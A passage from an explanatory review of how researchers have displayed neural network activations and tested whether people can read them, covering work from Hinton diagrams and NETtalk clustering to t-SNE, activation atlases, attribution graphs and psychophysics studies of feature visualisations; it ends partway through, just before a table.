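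This is the clearest learning result from any display of a network's code, and it took very little practice. But the network's processing had already made the task much easier. Song and colleagues used labels for the sounds and speakers to separate what someone was saying from the speaker's sex and dialect, and the faces showed only what was said. Two people saying "potatoes" produced similar faces, whereas their spectrograms would also reflect differences between their voices. The digits used the same audio code and also beat the spectrograms, so the faces account for only part of the advantage. For single speech sounds, as opposed to words, digits did slightly better than high-resolution faces (91.8 per cent compared with 87.0).

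The spectrogram readers had also had very little practice. In the experiment by Greene and colleagues, people learned 50 words from spectrograms in 22 hours of training. Nobody knows whether the faces would still have an advantage after that much practice, or whether people could learn 50 words from the faces.

Song and colleagues also measured how much of the original sound a computer could recover from the pictures. A simple mathematical compression kept the most, with a signal about 200 times as strong as the error, but the researchers considered it unsuitable because its pictures changed too erratically. For the high-resolution faces, the signal was only about 1.6 times as strong as the error. The low-resolution faces preserved more of the sound than the high-resolution ones, yet people did about equally well with both. A readable display of activations might also have to leave out a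 lot of information, and its designer would have to decide what to keep.

Showing a network's activations as faces could also mislead the people reading them. Viewers can't help noticing that a face looks angry or resembles someone they know, and these impressions may have nothing to do with what the face encodes. For example, someone testing a network for deception might find it hard to ignore a sinister face.

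On the ladder, the learning experiment tests whether people can name the input using a processed display. Two of the words were similar, and using different speakers made it harder to succeed by memorising one picture per word. The test included only words that participants had practised, so it doesn't show whether they had learned a code or only how to recognise four kinds of video.

### Categories drawn from a network's space

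The largest experiment in this area had 2,880 participants. In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) used a network's activations to divide photographs into categories, then asked participants to learn the categories from the photographs, without seeing or hearing any activations.

Peterson and colleagues began by comparing people's ratings of how similar photographs were with similarities calculated from several image classifiers. More than 1,200 people gave 428,400 ratings of pairs of photographs from six sets: animals, cars, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. The best match came from the 4,096 activations in the last hidden layer of a network called VGG, which explained 58 per cent of the variation in the ratings for animals but only 19 per cent for furniture.

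The researchers then gave each activation a weight. If fᵢₖ is the activation of unit k for image i, the adjusted similarity of images i and j is

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ.

Without adjustment, every weight w is 1. Suppose a network has two units, and three photographs produce the activations P = (3, 1), Q = (3, −1) and R = (1, 1). The similarity of P and Q is 9 − 1 = 8, and that of P and R is 3 + 1 = 4, so P is more similar to Q than to R. If people mostly care about whatever the second unit responds to, the weights might become 0.2 and 2, while the activations stay the same. The similarities are then −0.2 and 2.6, so P is more similar to R.

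Fitting the weights to the human ratings raised the explained variation to 84 per cent for animals and 67 per cent for furniture. In a stricter test, where the photographs used for testing were left out of the fitting, the figures were 74 and 35 per cent. Weights learned from animals explained only 2 per cent of the variation for furniture.

For the learning experiment, Peterson and colleagues took 120 new photographs from each set and used k-means to divide them into two, three or four categories, based on either the original or the adjusted similarities. Participants saw the photographs one by one, pressed a key to categorize each and found out whether they were right. The experiment had 72 versions with 40 people in each. Half the versions used categories from older, hand-designed measures of edges and texture instead of a network, so about 1,440 people learned categories from a network.

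People improved with practice on both kinds of network category, but they did better with the adjusted ones and improved faster on them in the early trials. Categories based on edges and texture were much harder. The adjusted animal categories also look more sensible to people. For example, they separate primates from four-legged animals, which the original categories grouped together.

Each photograph appeared only once, so participants couldn't succeed by memorising it. In a sense, they were predicting which group the network's activations would place a new photograph in, but they could do this because the photographs in each group looked alike. The participants saw only the photographs, so they are effectively the control group for an experiment nobody has run, in which people read the activations themselves.

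A designer whose display groups or compresses activations can weight them so that the groups make sense to viewers. But the original categories may seem strange because the network treats those images as similar, and the weighting would hide this similarity. Someone looking for unexpected behaviour would therefore have reason to prefer the original categories, even though they were harder to learn.

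Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, ran two similar experiments, but used properties that other researchers had derived from human similarity judgements rather than from a network, such as how metallic an object is or how much it has to do with food. In one task, 91 people delivered pictured gifts to two dinosaurs and learned their opposite tastes over 120 trials, with no image repeated. In the other, 82 people chose between two images in each of 60 trials to earn points. Both groups worked out the relevant property within a few trials.

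Demircan and colleagues used neural networks only after the human experiment. For each of 86 networks, they trained a simple linear model on the network's representations of the same images that each participant had seen so far. The best of these models learned about as well as the people did. A linear probe can therefore match a person even when both get only a few dozen examples, at least if the network's representation already makes the property easy to extract. This weakens one possible argument for using human readers, that they need fewer labelled examples than probes do.

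The representations that best predicted people's choices mostly came from CLIP models, which learn by matching images with their captions. In the dinosaur task, 16 of the 86 representations predicted the choices better than the properties that defined the right answers, and 14 of those 16 were from CLIP models. Networks that other researchers had modified to be more human-like did not consistently predict choices better than the unmodified versions. The weights in the earlier experiment succeeded, but Peterson and colleagues fitted them separately to each kind of object and tested them on the same kind, so a general-purpose adjustment may be harder to find.

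### Language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained people to read a language model's activations and then measured what they learned. Some recent projects have tried to make such activations audible, mainly as art or exploration.

*Dialog* (Füllemann, 2025), a master's thesis at Zurich University of the Arts, presents a virtual-reality experience in which people talk to a language model and hear its internal vectors as bell-like notes and four-part harmony. The user's own movements produce sounds from recordings of a cello and a koto, a Japanese string instrument. Füllemann wanted to encourage people to experiment and perhaps to interact with AI more consciously. He ran a qualitative user test to improve the design, not to find out whether listeners could identify an input or predict a reply.

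*Listening to Black Boxes* (Yu, 2026) describes a student project that turns a model's internal values into pitch, loudness and timbre. Yu argues that a language model's repetitive structure allows its values to be laid out naturally over time. That would give listeners a rhythm to follow, as the sonified seizures did. Yu also asks whether a well-trained model might sound more beautiful than a poor one. Listeners could help answer this, but the project description reports no test with them.

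## How researchers have looked at networks since the 1980s

Researchers studied pictures of neural networks decades before anyone played activations to listeners, but they almost never tested how well viewers understood the pictures. Usually, an expert noticed a pattern in a display and drew a conclusion, which someone else sometimes checked. Several of the most convincing patterns were real but didn't mean what the viewer first thought.

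### Hinton diagrams

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) popularized back-propagation, the method engineers still use to train most networks. One of the paper's networks answered questions such as "Who is Colin's aunt?" about two invented families, one English and one Italian, with 12 members each and identical family trees. Each person had an input unit, and all 24 input units fed into the same six hidden units.

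Rumelhart and colleagues drew each of the 144 weights as a rectangle to see what the hidden units had learned. White rectangles were positive weights, black ones were negative, and larger weights had larger areas. People now call this a Hinton diagram. Each hidden unit had its own block, with the English people in the top row and their Italian counterparts below. Contrasting rows meant that a unit separated the nationalities, which was mainly what unit 1 did. Most of the other units ignored nationality. Unit 2 encoded a person's generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family.

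In a longer account of the same network, Hinton notes that none of the six units encoded a person's sex, which was surprising at first. A word like "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer, so the network did not have to encode Colin's sex.

The diagram was unusually easy to read. Only one person's input unit was on at a time, so apart from a constant, each weight was a hidden unit's entire response to that person. The layout put matching people together, and its readers had invented the family trees. To make the weights easier to interpret, Rumelhart and colleagues also shrank each one by 0.2 per cent after every update, so that only useful weights stayed large.

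There is less evidence that they read it correctly. They trained the network on 100 of the 104 family relationships and tested it on the remaining four. Hinton reports that it got all four right in one run and three in another. This is consistent with the network having learned about generations and branches, but the test didn't check whether changing unit 2 would cause errors about generations.

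Hinton diagrams don't show how units are connected or how weights change over time. Wejchert and Tesauro, in *Neural Network Visualization*, therefore drew the network itself, with triangles pointing along the connections, and animated it during training. They watched small networks learn to recognise symmetrical patterns, and saw that the signs of the weights into the hidden units were settled early. In runs that failed, one of the two hidden units usually had the wrong signs and followed a different path. This suggested that starting both units in the right directions could improve training. The animations also exposed errors in the code. But their ordinary workstation could animate only about 30 weights in real time, and they left networks with thousands of units for later work.

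### What the clusters in NETtalk meant

In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987), Sejnowski and Rosenberg studied NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights that took in seven letters at a time and produced the speech sound for the middle one. They displayed its 80 hidden units as two rows of white squares, with larger squares for more active units. About a fifth of the units were highly active for any given input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities, and researchers would now call those units polysemantic.

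Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, writes that direct inspection worked for many smaller networks but is difficult or impossible with hundreds of hidden units. The alternative was to have a computer group the activation vectors by hierarchical clustering, which joins the two most similar vectors, then the next most similar vectors or groups, until everything belongs to one tree. If three sounds have the vectors (9, 1), (8, 2) and (1, 9), the first two join at a distance of about 1.4, and the third joins them at a much greater distance.

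Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the hidden activations for each of 79 letter-sound pairings and grouped the averages into a tree, which separated vowels from consonants completely. They then trained networks from three different random starting points and got nearly the same tree, although the weights were completely different and they couldn't match individual units across the networks.

Rosenberg found that a similar network seemed to arrange vowels by where the tongue is in the mouth, from front to back and from high to low, although nothing in its training data described the mouth. A weighted combination of three factors from the hidden activations matched textbook values for both dimensions with a correlation of 0.96. Fitting three factors of pure noise to only ten vowels would typically give a correlation of nearly 0.6, far below 0.96. The network also tended to confuse vowels that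 were close together in this arrangement.

Rosenberg then ran the same analysis on the dictionary, using only how often each vowel was spelled with each letter. The front-to-back dimension appeared again, with a correlation of 0.95, and height appeared less clearly, at 0.79. The pattern was real, but most of it was already present in English spelling. For example, the vowels in "beat" and "bit", which are both high and at the front of the mouth, are both often spelled with "e" or "i". The network had not learned a model of the mouth, though without the dictionary check a viewer could easily have believed that it had.

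### Elman's word classes

Elman (1990) found something similar in a network that predicted the next word in simple sentences. He generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 words, giving each word an arbitrary code that revealed nothing about its meaning. After training, he averaged each word's 150 hidden activations over all its contexts and clustered the averages. The resulting tree separated nouns from verbs, then animate from inanimate nouns, then humans from animals. When he replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", without further training, "zog" took the place "man" had held in the tree.

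In a footnote, Elman reported Tony Plate's warning that averaging each word's hidden activations could produce sensible clusters even in a network that had learned nothing. The activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow similar words. Elman recommended clustering individual occurrences of words as a check.

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated Elman's experiment. When they averaged the hidden-unit activations by the current word, as he had, nouns and verbs separated poorly, perhaps partly because their network predicted less accurately than his. They got much better clusters when they averaged by the word the network was supposed to predict next. They also clustered words without the network, using the probabilities of what followed each word in the sentences. The resulting tree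 was very similar to the one they got from the network with Elman's method, so the hidden units largely reflected statistics that could be calculated directly from the text.

None of this makes the clusters false, since a network that predicts words has to pick up such statistics somehow. But a person who looks at the tree and says that the network "understands" animals is adding something the tree doesn't show. Artificial data can make interpretations easier to check. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained a similar network on strings from a known grammar, and their cluster analyses showed that the hidden units recorded information about the path through that grammar.

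Familiar categories are also the easiest to notice. The speech networks in *Learning the hidden structure of speech* developed some units for vowels and consonants and others for features that don't match the standard distinctions. A researcher looking for textbook categories would probably dismiss the others as noise.

### Live displays

By the mid-2010s, people could watch a network respond to them. At a 2014 conference, Yosinski and Lipson connected a video camera to an image classifier and let visitors see the activations they caused (*Playing with Convnets*). The pair called the experience "surprisingly fun and informative". *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Deep Visualization Toolbox, which displays the activations at every layer as an image or webcam feed changes. Yosinski's page for the toolbox shows a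 unit that responds to car wheels.

Yosinski and colleagues reported that watching live activations "helps build valuable intuitions". This is plausible because the user can hold up an object, cover half of it and see what changes. People who used the vibrating chair also learned faster when they controlled the camera. The chair experiments measured that improvement, but Yosinski and colleagues based their claim on their own experience with their toolbox.

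Google's TensorFlow Playground, released in 2016, makes experimenting even easier. It runs in a web browser and trains a tiny network to separate orange and blue dots on a square. Each unit appears as a small coloured map of its response at every point of the square. Since the network's basic inputs are a horizontal and a vertical position, the map shows everything the unit can do. Nobody can draw such a map for a neuron in a language model, because a square can't show every possible text.

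In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) studied networks that read text one character at a time and predicted the next character. Each network had memory cells, units whose values carry over from one character to the next. The researchers chose a cell and coloured every character of a passage according to the cell's value, from red for −1 to blue for +1.

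Some of the cells were easy to interpret. One cell's value started high on each line and fell slowly until the next line break, so it seemed to count characters. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or became more active as code became more deeply indented. The quotation cell kept track of a passage of about 230 characters, although the training method couldn't directly detect dependencies longer than 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell learned from shorter quotations and generalised.

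This display puts one raw activation next to the input that produced it, so the viewer can form a hypothesis and test it on the next line. It can't test *naming what the input was about* on the ladder of tests, because the viewer can already see the input. The researchers also picked the clearest cells from among many in the network, and Karpathy admitted in a blog post that such interpretations were slightly hand-wavy.

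*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) describes a cell that is active inside quotations, but it gives better evidence that the networks as a whole used distant context. The best network predicted *War and Peace* more accurately than a statistical model that used only the last 20 characters. This doesn't prove that the quotation cell makes the network close the quotation marks. Testing that would require changing the cell's value halfway through a quotation and seeing whether the network still closes it.

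### Drawing an image to excite a unit

A live display depends on what the user thinks of showing the network. Feature visualisation works in the other direction, by computing an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible:

1. Start with an image x of random noise and run the network to get the unit's activation, a(x).
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would change a(x).
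3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the activation.
4. Repeat hundreds of times.

Each step is x ← x + η∇ₓ[a(x) − λR(x)], where η is the step size, ∇ₓ gives the effect of each pixel on the bracketed quantity, and R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images.

For a unit in the first layer, a(x) is essentially a weighted sum of the pixels, so the best direction is always the same and the image becomes a picture of the unit's weights. This is in effect a Hinton diagram with each weight placed at the position of its pixel. In deeper layers, the best direction depends on the current image, so different starting points can lead to quite different pictures for the same unit.

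Without the penalty, the result is often a high-frequency pattern that excites the unit but looks like static to a person. Yosinski and colleagues introduced several ways to prevent this, such as blurring the image slightly between steps, and got clearer pictures. These methods complicate interpretation because the final image reflects both the unit and the designer's idea of what an image should look like. They would produce a more natural-looking image even for a unit that responds to fine static.

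Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* explains the appeal of attaching pictures to neurons. Learning that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" doesn't help even an expert, but with a picture attached, a researcher might recognise a detector for floppy ears and see that it makes "Labrador retriever" or "beagle" more likely. The picture shows what the neuron detects, so the researcher no longer has to learn what 538 means. The next section covers experiments on how well other people understand such pictures.

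The same method can produce sounds. In the University of Maryland's Sonifier, users can listen to sounds that activate the features of a speech-recognition network. Early layers respond to simple sounds and preserve details such as the pitch of a speaker's voice, while deep layers respond to words and parts of words, mostly regardless of who is speaking. The skin-cancer sonification, by contrast, turned the activations themselves into sound.

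### Maps and their distortions

Another approach is to plot many activation vectors on one map, so that similar inputs appear close together. *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (Raghu and Schmidt, 2020) divides the methods into linear ones, which use weighted sums of the original numbers, and non-linear ones, which can bend the data to preserve its local shape. The best-known non-linear method is t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008.

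For each vector xᵢ, t-SNE first divides a total weight of 1 among the other vectors xⱼ in proportion to exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²), so close neighbours get most of it. It chooses the width σᵢ separately for each vector so that every vector has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity, often between 5 and 50. t-SNE then averages the weights from xᵢ to xⱼ and from xⱼ to xᵢ to get a similarity pᵢⱼ for each pair.

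The program then scatters points yᵢ over a flat page and gives each pair a similarity qᵢⱼ, proportional to 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²). It moves the points around to reduce

C = Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

This formula penalises separating neighbours much more than putting distant points together. Suppose a pair of neighbours has p = 0.1, but the page puts them so far apart that q = 0.01. That pair adds 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, to the total. If a distant pair with p = 0.01 appears close together, with q = 0.1, its own term is about −0.02. This second mistake raises the total only because the similarities must add up to 1, which leaves less for other pairs. As a result, t-SNE mainly keeps neighbours together and preserves other relationships much less reliably.

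*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson, 2016) shows how t-SNE maps can mislead readers. The size of a cluster means little, because t-SNE sets a separate neighborhood width for each point, which makes tight groups expand and loose ones contract. The gaps between clusters may mean nothing. Random noise can form convincing clumps when the perplexity is low, and changing the perplexity can rearrange the whole map. People learning to read these maps would therefore need practice on maps made with different settings, or they would learn accidents of one layout.

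Karpathy and colleagues used t-SNE to compare whole models rather than inputs. Each point on the map was a network, and two networks were treated as more similar the more often they predicted the same most likely next character. The simplest type of network formed its own cluster, while two more advanced types mixed together. The researchers chose this measure because it gave more stable results than an alternative, so the map depends partly on that choice. The percentages of agreement would be better evidence of similarity than the distances on the map.

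Google's Embedding Projector, also from 2016, partly addresses this problem. It shows thousands of vectors in two or three dimensions using several methods, including t-SNE. When the user clicks on a point, it lists the nearest neighbours in the original space, so the user can check whether points that look close really are.

### The grand tour

The grand tour, which Daniel Asimov described in 1985, avoids t-SNE's distortions by only projecting the data onto planes. The program picks two perpendicular directions u and v, each of length 1, and plots every vector x at the point (u·x, v·x). It then gradually turns u and v, so the viewer sees the data rotate through many views.

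An orthogonal projection never puts two points further apart than they are, so a gap between groups in any view is real. Points that coincide in one view may still be far apart. For example, the vectors (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5) land on the same spot in a view of the first two coordinates, then move 5 apart as the view turns to show the third. The viewer has to remember which points moved together, a skill that could plausibly improve with practice.

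Mingwei Li, Zhenge Zhao and Carlos Scheidegger applied the tour to image classifiers in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020). For a network that recognises handwritten digits, they could watch images of the digit 1 move into place during training, and images of 7 some time later. The network's error rates for those digits fell at the same times, so in this case an independent measurement confirmed what they saw.

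That network has ten outputs, which give only 45 pairs of axes. A vector of 4,096 numbers has 8,386,560 pairs, which would take 97 days to view at one second each. Viewing the data in random directions is no better. If two clusters are 10 units apart, they will typically appear about 10 × √(2/4,096), or 0.22, units apart on a random plane. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the two will overlap almost completely in that view. The tour therefore works best after a program has reduced the data to a few dimensions, so the tour is also a processed display.

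### Atlases and circuits

In *Activation Atlas* (2019), Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and colleagues introduced activation atlases, which combine maps with feature visualisation. They ran a million photographs through an image classifier, collected one activation vector from a random position in each, and arranged the vectors on a page with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE. They then divided the page into a grid, averaged the vectors in each square and computed an image that would produce that average. Across the resulting grid of images, fur gradually changes into feathers or fabric.

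The team compared the parts of the atlas that favoured "grey whale" with those that favoured "great white shark" and noticed something that looked like the stitching on a baseball among the shark images. When they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier changed its answer to great white shark. This is an impressive prediction of the model's behaviour, because someone who saw only the photograph would hardly have thought of trying a baseball. To know how reliable this kind of reading is, one would also need to count the failed predictions.

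*Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, examined how a network computes its features, which an atlas doesn't show. It opened a series on "circuits" in the online journal *Distill*. A circuit is a group of units together with the weights between them. In one example, a unit for cars receives positive weights from a window detector at the top of its field of view and from a wheel detector at the bottom. With pictures attached to the units, the weights appear to combine windows and wheels into a car. The next layer is harder to interpret because the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs.

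The team tested its interpretation of other units, the curve detectors, much more thoroughly. They drew artificial curves at different angles, hand-sorted hundreds of photographs that weren't limited to the strongest examples, and eventually wrote their own set of weights that produced similar detectors. These tests supported the hypothesis they had formed by looking.

Sharkey and colleagues connect this interest in single units to the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which treats the individual neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. They note that attention patterns, which show where a language model takes information from, look easy to read but can also mislead. Networks often solve problems in ways people wouldn't guess. Some image classifiers recognise a fish by the fingers of the person holding it, and a small network similar to a language model learned to add numbers using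 a method based on waves, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

### Feature browsers and attribution graphs

The feature browser is today's counterpart to the Hinton diagram. Neuronpedia, for example, gives each entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary its own page, with the texts that activate it most strongly, a chart of how often it is active, and the words it makes more likely. The reader looks for what the texts have in common, as Karpathy's readers did with coloured characters.

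If a person spent five minutes on each page, a dictionary of 16,000 entries would take 1,333 hours, and one with a million entries would take about 42 working years. Other models therefore write most of the labels. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 feedforward neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, though most of the explanations predicted the neurons' behaviour poorly. Verbalisers go further and describe whole activation vectors in words.

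An attribution graph shows how features combined to produce one particular answer. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025):

1. Researchers train a substitute for the model's feedforward networks that works with a large dictionary of features, most of them inactive at any moment.
2. They run a prompt and add a correction wherever the substitute differs from the original, so that the final output is the same.
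3. A program calculates how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the answer.
4. It removes the weakest contributions, which leaves a diagram of features joined by arrows.
5. A person reads the example texts for the remaining features, names them and merges those that seem to do the same job.

For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the simplified graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then, together with "say a capital", to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is the right kind of evidence for explaining why the model gives the answer it does.

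Producing such a clear diagram takes skilled labour. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words, and that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. The last step, merging features, relies heavily on judgement, and two people could merge the same features differently. Arora and colleagues' work on verb agreement suggests that attribution graphs may become simpler if they can use a model's own neurons, but somebody still has to work out what each neuron does.

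Readers of attribution graphs are perhaps the closest counterpart today to Victor Zue, who read spectrograms. They spend long hours with one kind of display and presumably get better at reading it. Nobody seems to have measured how much better, or whether an experienced reader's first impression of a graph predicts the result of an intervention on the network.

### Interfaces for thinking, and an illusion in BERT

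Some of the people who built these tools also wanted to extend what people could see and understand. In *Visualizing Representations* (2015), Olah suggested that networks' learned representations could help people explore data they have no natural way of seeing. Shan Carter and the physicist Michael Nielsen went further in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), arguing that users of a good interface absorb its operations and begin to think with them, as people do with maps or written numbers. One of their examples was a typeface design tool that uses a network's internal code to provide controls for making letters bolder or narrower. The network has learned from real fonts that bold letters need other adjustments too, and a user who tries the controls may pick up these relationships.

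Carter and Nielsen's idea resembles Quintin Pope's hope that people could absorb a model's abstractions. But a user of the typeface tool learns about letters, not the activation vector behind the controls, so the example is better evidence that people can learn a model's concepts than that they can read its activations. Carter and Nielsen gave an argument and demonstrations but didn't test what users had learned.

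Most of the examples in this tradition are also visual. A common objection is that vision models seem easy to interpret because people are already very good at understanding flat images in which neighbouring points belong together. A researcher who recognises a "floppy ear" in a feature visualisation is drawing mostly on a lifetime of seeing dogs. Text is harder to study this way because its inputs are separate tokens. A program can't shift a word slightly towards another and get a sensible word in between, so researchers usually have to rely on examples from existing text.

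Those examples can be very misleading, as Tolga Bolukbasi, Adam Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers searched for the sentences that most strongly activated individual units in its final layer. A unit's top sentences often had an obvious theme, which suggested that the unit encoded it. When the researchers searched a different collection of text, the same unit's top sentences often had a clear but completely different theme. The same happened with directions that combined many units.

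Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood and have something in common. Each collection of text also covers only a small part of the language, and different collections fill different regions. Searching encyclopedia articles therefore turns up sentences from a different neighbourhood than searching questions from a website, and a human reader finds a theme in each set.

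More practice with one dataset would make this mistake worse, because every new example would seem to confirm the reader's label. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. A training course for readers would have to do the same, mixing datasets during practice and keeping at least one only for the test.

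## Tests of whether people understand pictures of network features

Researchers began computing images to excite a network's units in 2009, but for about a decade nobody measured whether those images helped other people predict what a unit would do. Around 2020, a group at the University of Tübingen began to test this with methods from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive things. Participants look at pictures meant to explain a unit, then predict how strongly it will respond to new photographs.

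Participants in these tests predict an activation from an image, which is the reverse of reading activations to work out what the image was. The tests are still relevant because many processed displays rely on pictures like these to show what each unit means.

### The two-choice test

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) gave participants a two-choice test about the image classifier Inception V1. Participants saw images that activated a feature weakly on the left and images that activated it strongly on the right, then picked which of two new photographs belonged with those on the right. They also rated their confidence and saw the correct answer after each trial.

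In one trial, the computed images on the right contained eyes and earthy colours, while those on the left contained eyes and shapes like arms and legs. One of the photographs in the middle showed a frog, which has features from both sides, so the participant had to decide which features mattered. Eyes didn't help because they appeared on both sides, but the earthy colours appeared only on the right, and the frog was the correct answer. Of the ten people who saw this unit, eight chose correctly with computed images as examples and nine with real photographs.

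Across all units, these ten people were right 82 per cent of the time with computed images and 92 per cent with photographs, and they were almost four seconds faster with photographs. With no examples, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better. The photographs had an advantage because the test images were photographs too, but researchers usually want to know how a network responds to ordinary images.

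All ten participants already knew about this type of network. A second experiment compared ten such experts with 13 other people and found no significant difference between the groups. It also varied the number of examples. With a single strongly activating image, participants scored 73 per cent if it was a photograph and about 65 per cent if it was computed. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they scored 91 per cent for photographs and 72 per cent for computed images.

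### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

A person can pass the two-choice test without knowing exactly what excites the unit. If the unit responds to dogs' eyes, someone who thinks it responds to dogs' whole faces will usually give the right answer, because the two appear together. Computed images are supposed to help by isolating the cause of the response.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit. They covered part of each copy with a square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For a unit that responds to dogs' heads, that would be the copy with the head uncovered. Fifty people took each version of the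 test, and the researchers also calculated how well two simple rules would do.

| Examples or rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| Computed images | 68% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred except for one patch | 66–67% |
| No examples | 60% |
| Rule: choose the copy that shows more of the main object | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy where the square hides the plainer area | 63% |

People who saw the computed images therefore did only about five percentage points better than a rule that ignores the unit, and no better than people who saw photographs. The squares had a fixed size and shape, so they couldn't always cover exactly the part that mattered, and a more precise test might have shown a larger benefit.

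Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to *explaining why* on the ladder of tests, because participants predicted the effect of an intervention. But the intervention changed the image rather than the network, and the explanation covered one unit's response, not the network's answer.

### Larger networks and less extreme images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), asked whether units are easier to understand in larger and newer networks. They used the two-choice test on nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks. With photographs as examples, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network.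 None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, which was almost a decade old.

The 80 per cent accuracy depended on choosing extreme test images. For two of the networks, the researchers also tried photographs from the 99th percentile, and accuracy fell sharply, even though only one photograph in a hundred activates the unit more. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, and with computed examples a harder test brought it close to chance. The participants had learned something about the images that activate a unit most, but much less about how it responds to other images.

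### Right answers without understanding

People also get some of the correct answers in the easy version by elimination. If the weakly activating images show corn and so does one of the two test photographs, people can correctly choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which give almost no information about it. Participants should then have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for another, ViT-B/32. In the 2023 study, the scores were 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. Subtracting these new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their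 order.

Participants may also match images by their general appearance. Klindt and colleagues gave the 2023 trials to a program that had no information about the units and chose the photograph most similar to any of the nine strongly activating ones. For units in early layers, which tend to respond to colours and textures, the program predicted people's choices fairly well, with a score of up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did worse for later layers, where people presumably relied more on recognising objects. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that computed measures of how clear or similar a unit's example images look often outperformed human participants.

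An untrained network is a useful comparison because even random weights respond more to some textures than to others, and people might match those textures too. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) includes an untrained network in a test where people match groups of 24 images.

### From neurons to dictionary features

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly tested directions in activation space instead of single neurons. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin and colleagues split the activations behind each neuron's strongest images into ten directions and kept the one that was most often dominant. In the two-choice test, participants scored 83.5 per cent with these directions and 78.8 per cent with the neurons. The researchers then made it harder to answer by elimination by choosing weakly activating images with subjects similar to those of the strongly activating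 ones, and the scores were 85.1 and 76.2 per cent. In a third experiment, which added computed images, they were 80.0 and 74.1 per cent. The directions helped most in the deepest layers. The researchers tested only the dominant direction for each neuron, and the other nine may be harder to understand.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* tests people without offering them two choices. Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each of six vision models and explained each feature with a computed image, nine photographs and heatmaps showing where in each photograph the feature was active. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, while others described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers about 6,000 features and 13,400 responses from 377 people.

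A click's score depends on its percentile p, the share of the photograph's pixels with lower activation than the clicked pixel. If the average activation is at percentile m, the score is 50 × p/m for a click below the average and 50 + 50 × (p − m)/(1 − m) for one above it. With m = 0.7, a click at the 85th percentile scores 75 and one at the 35th scores 25.

In this example, random clicking would score 40 on average, not the 50 that the researchers describe as chance, because 70 per cent of clicks would land below the average activation. Someone who always clicked on the main object might do much better than random, as the rule about main objects did in the test with covered photographs. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging how well people understand any one of them.

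In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026), Colin, Oliver and Serre report the clicking experiment separately. It had 228 participants, and they compare its results with two measures of how closely similarity in each model matches similarity as people perceive it. All figures in the table are percentages.

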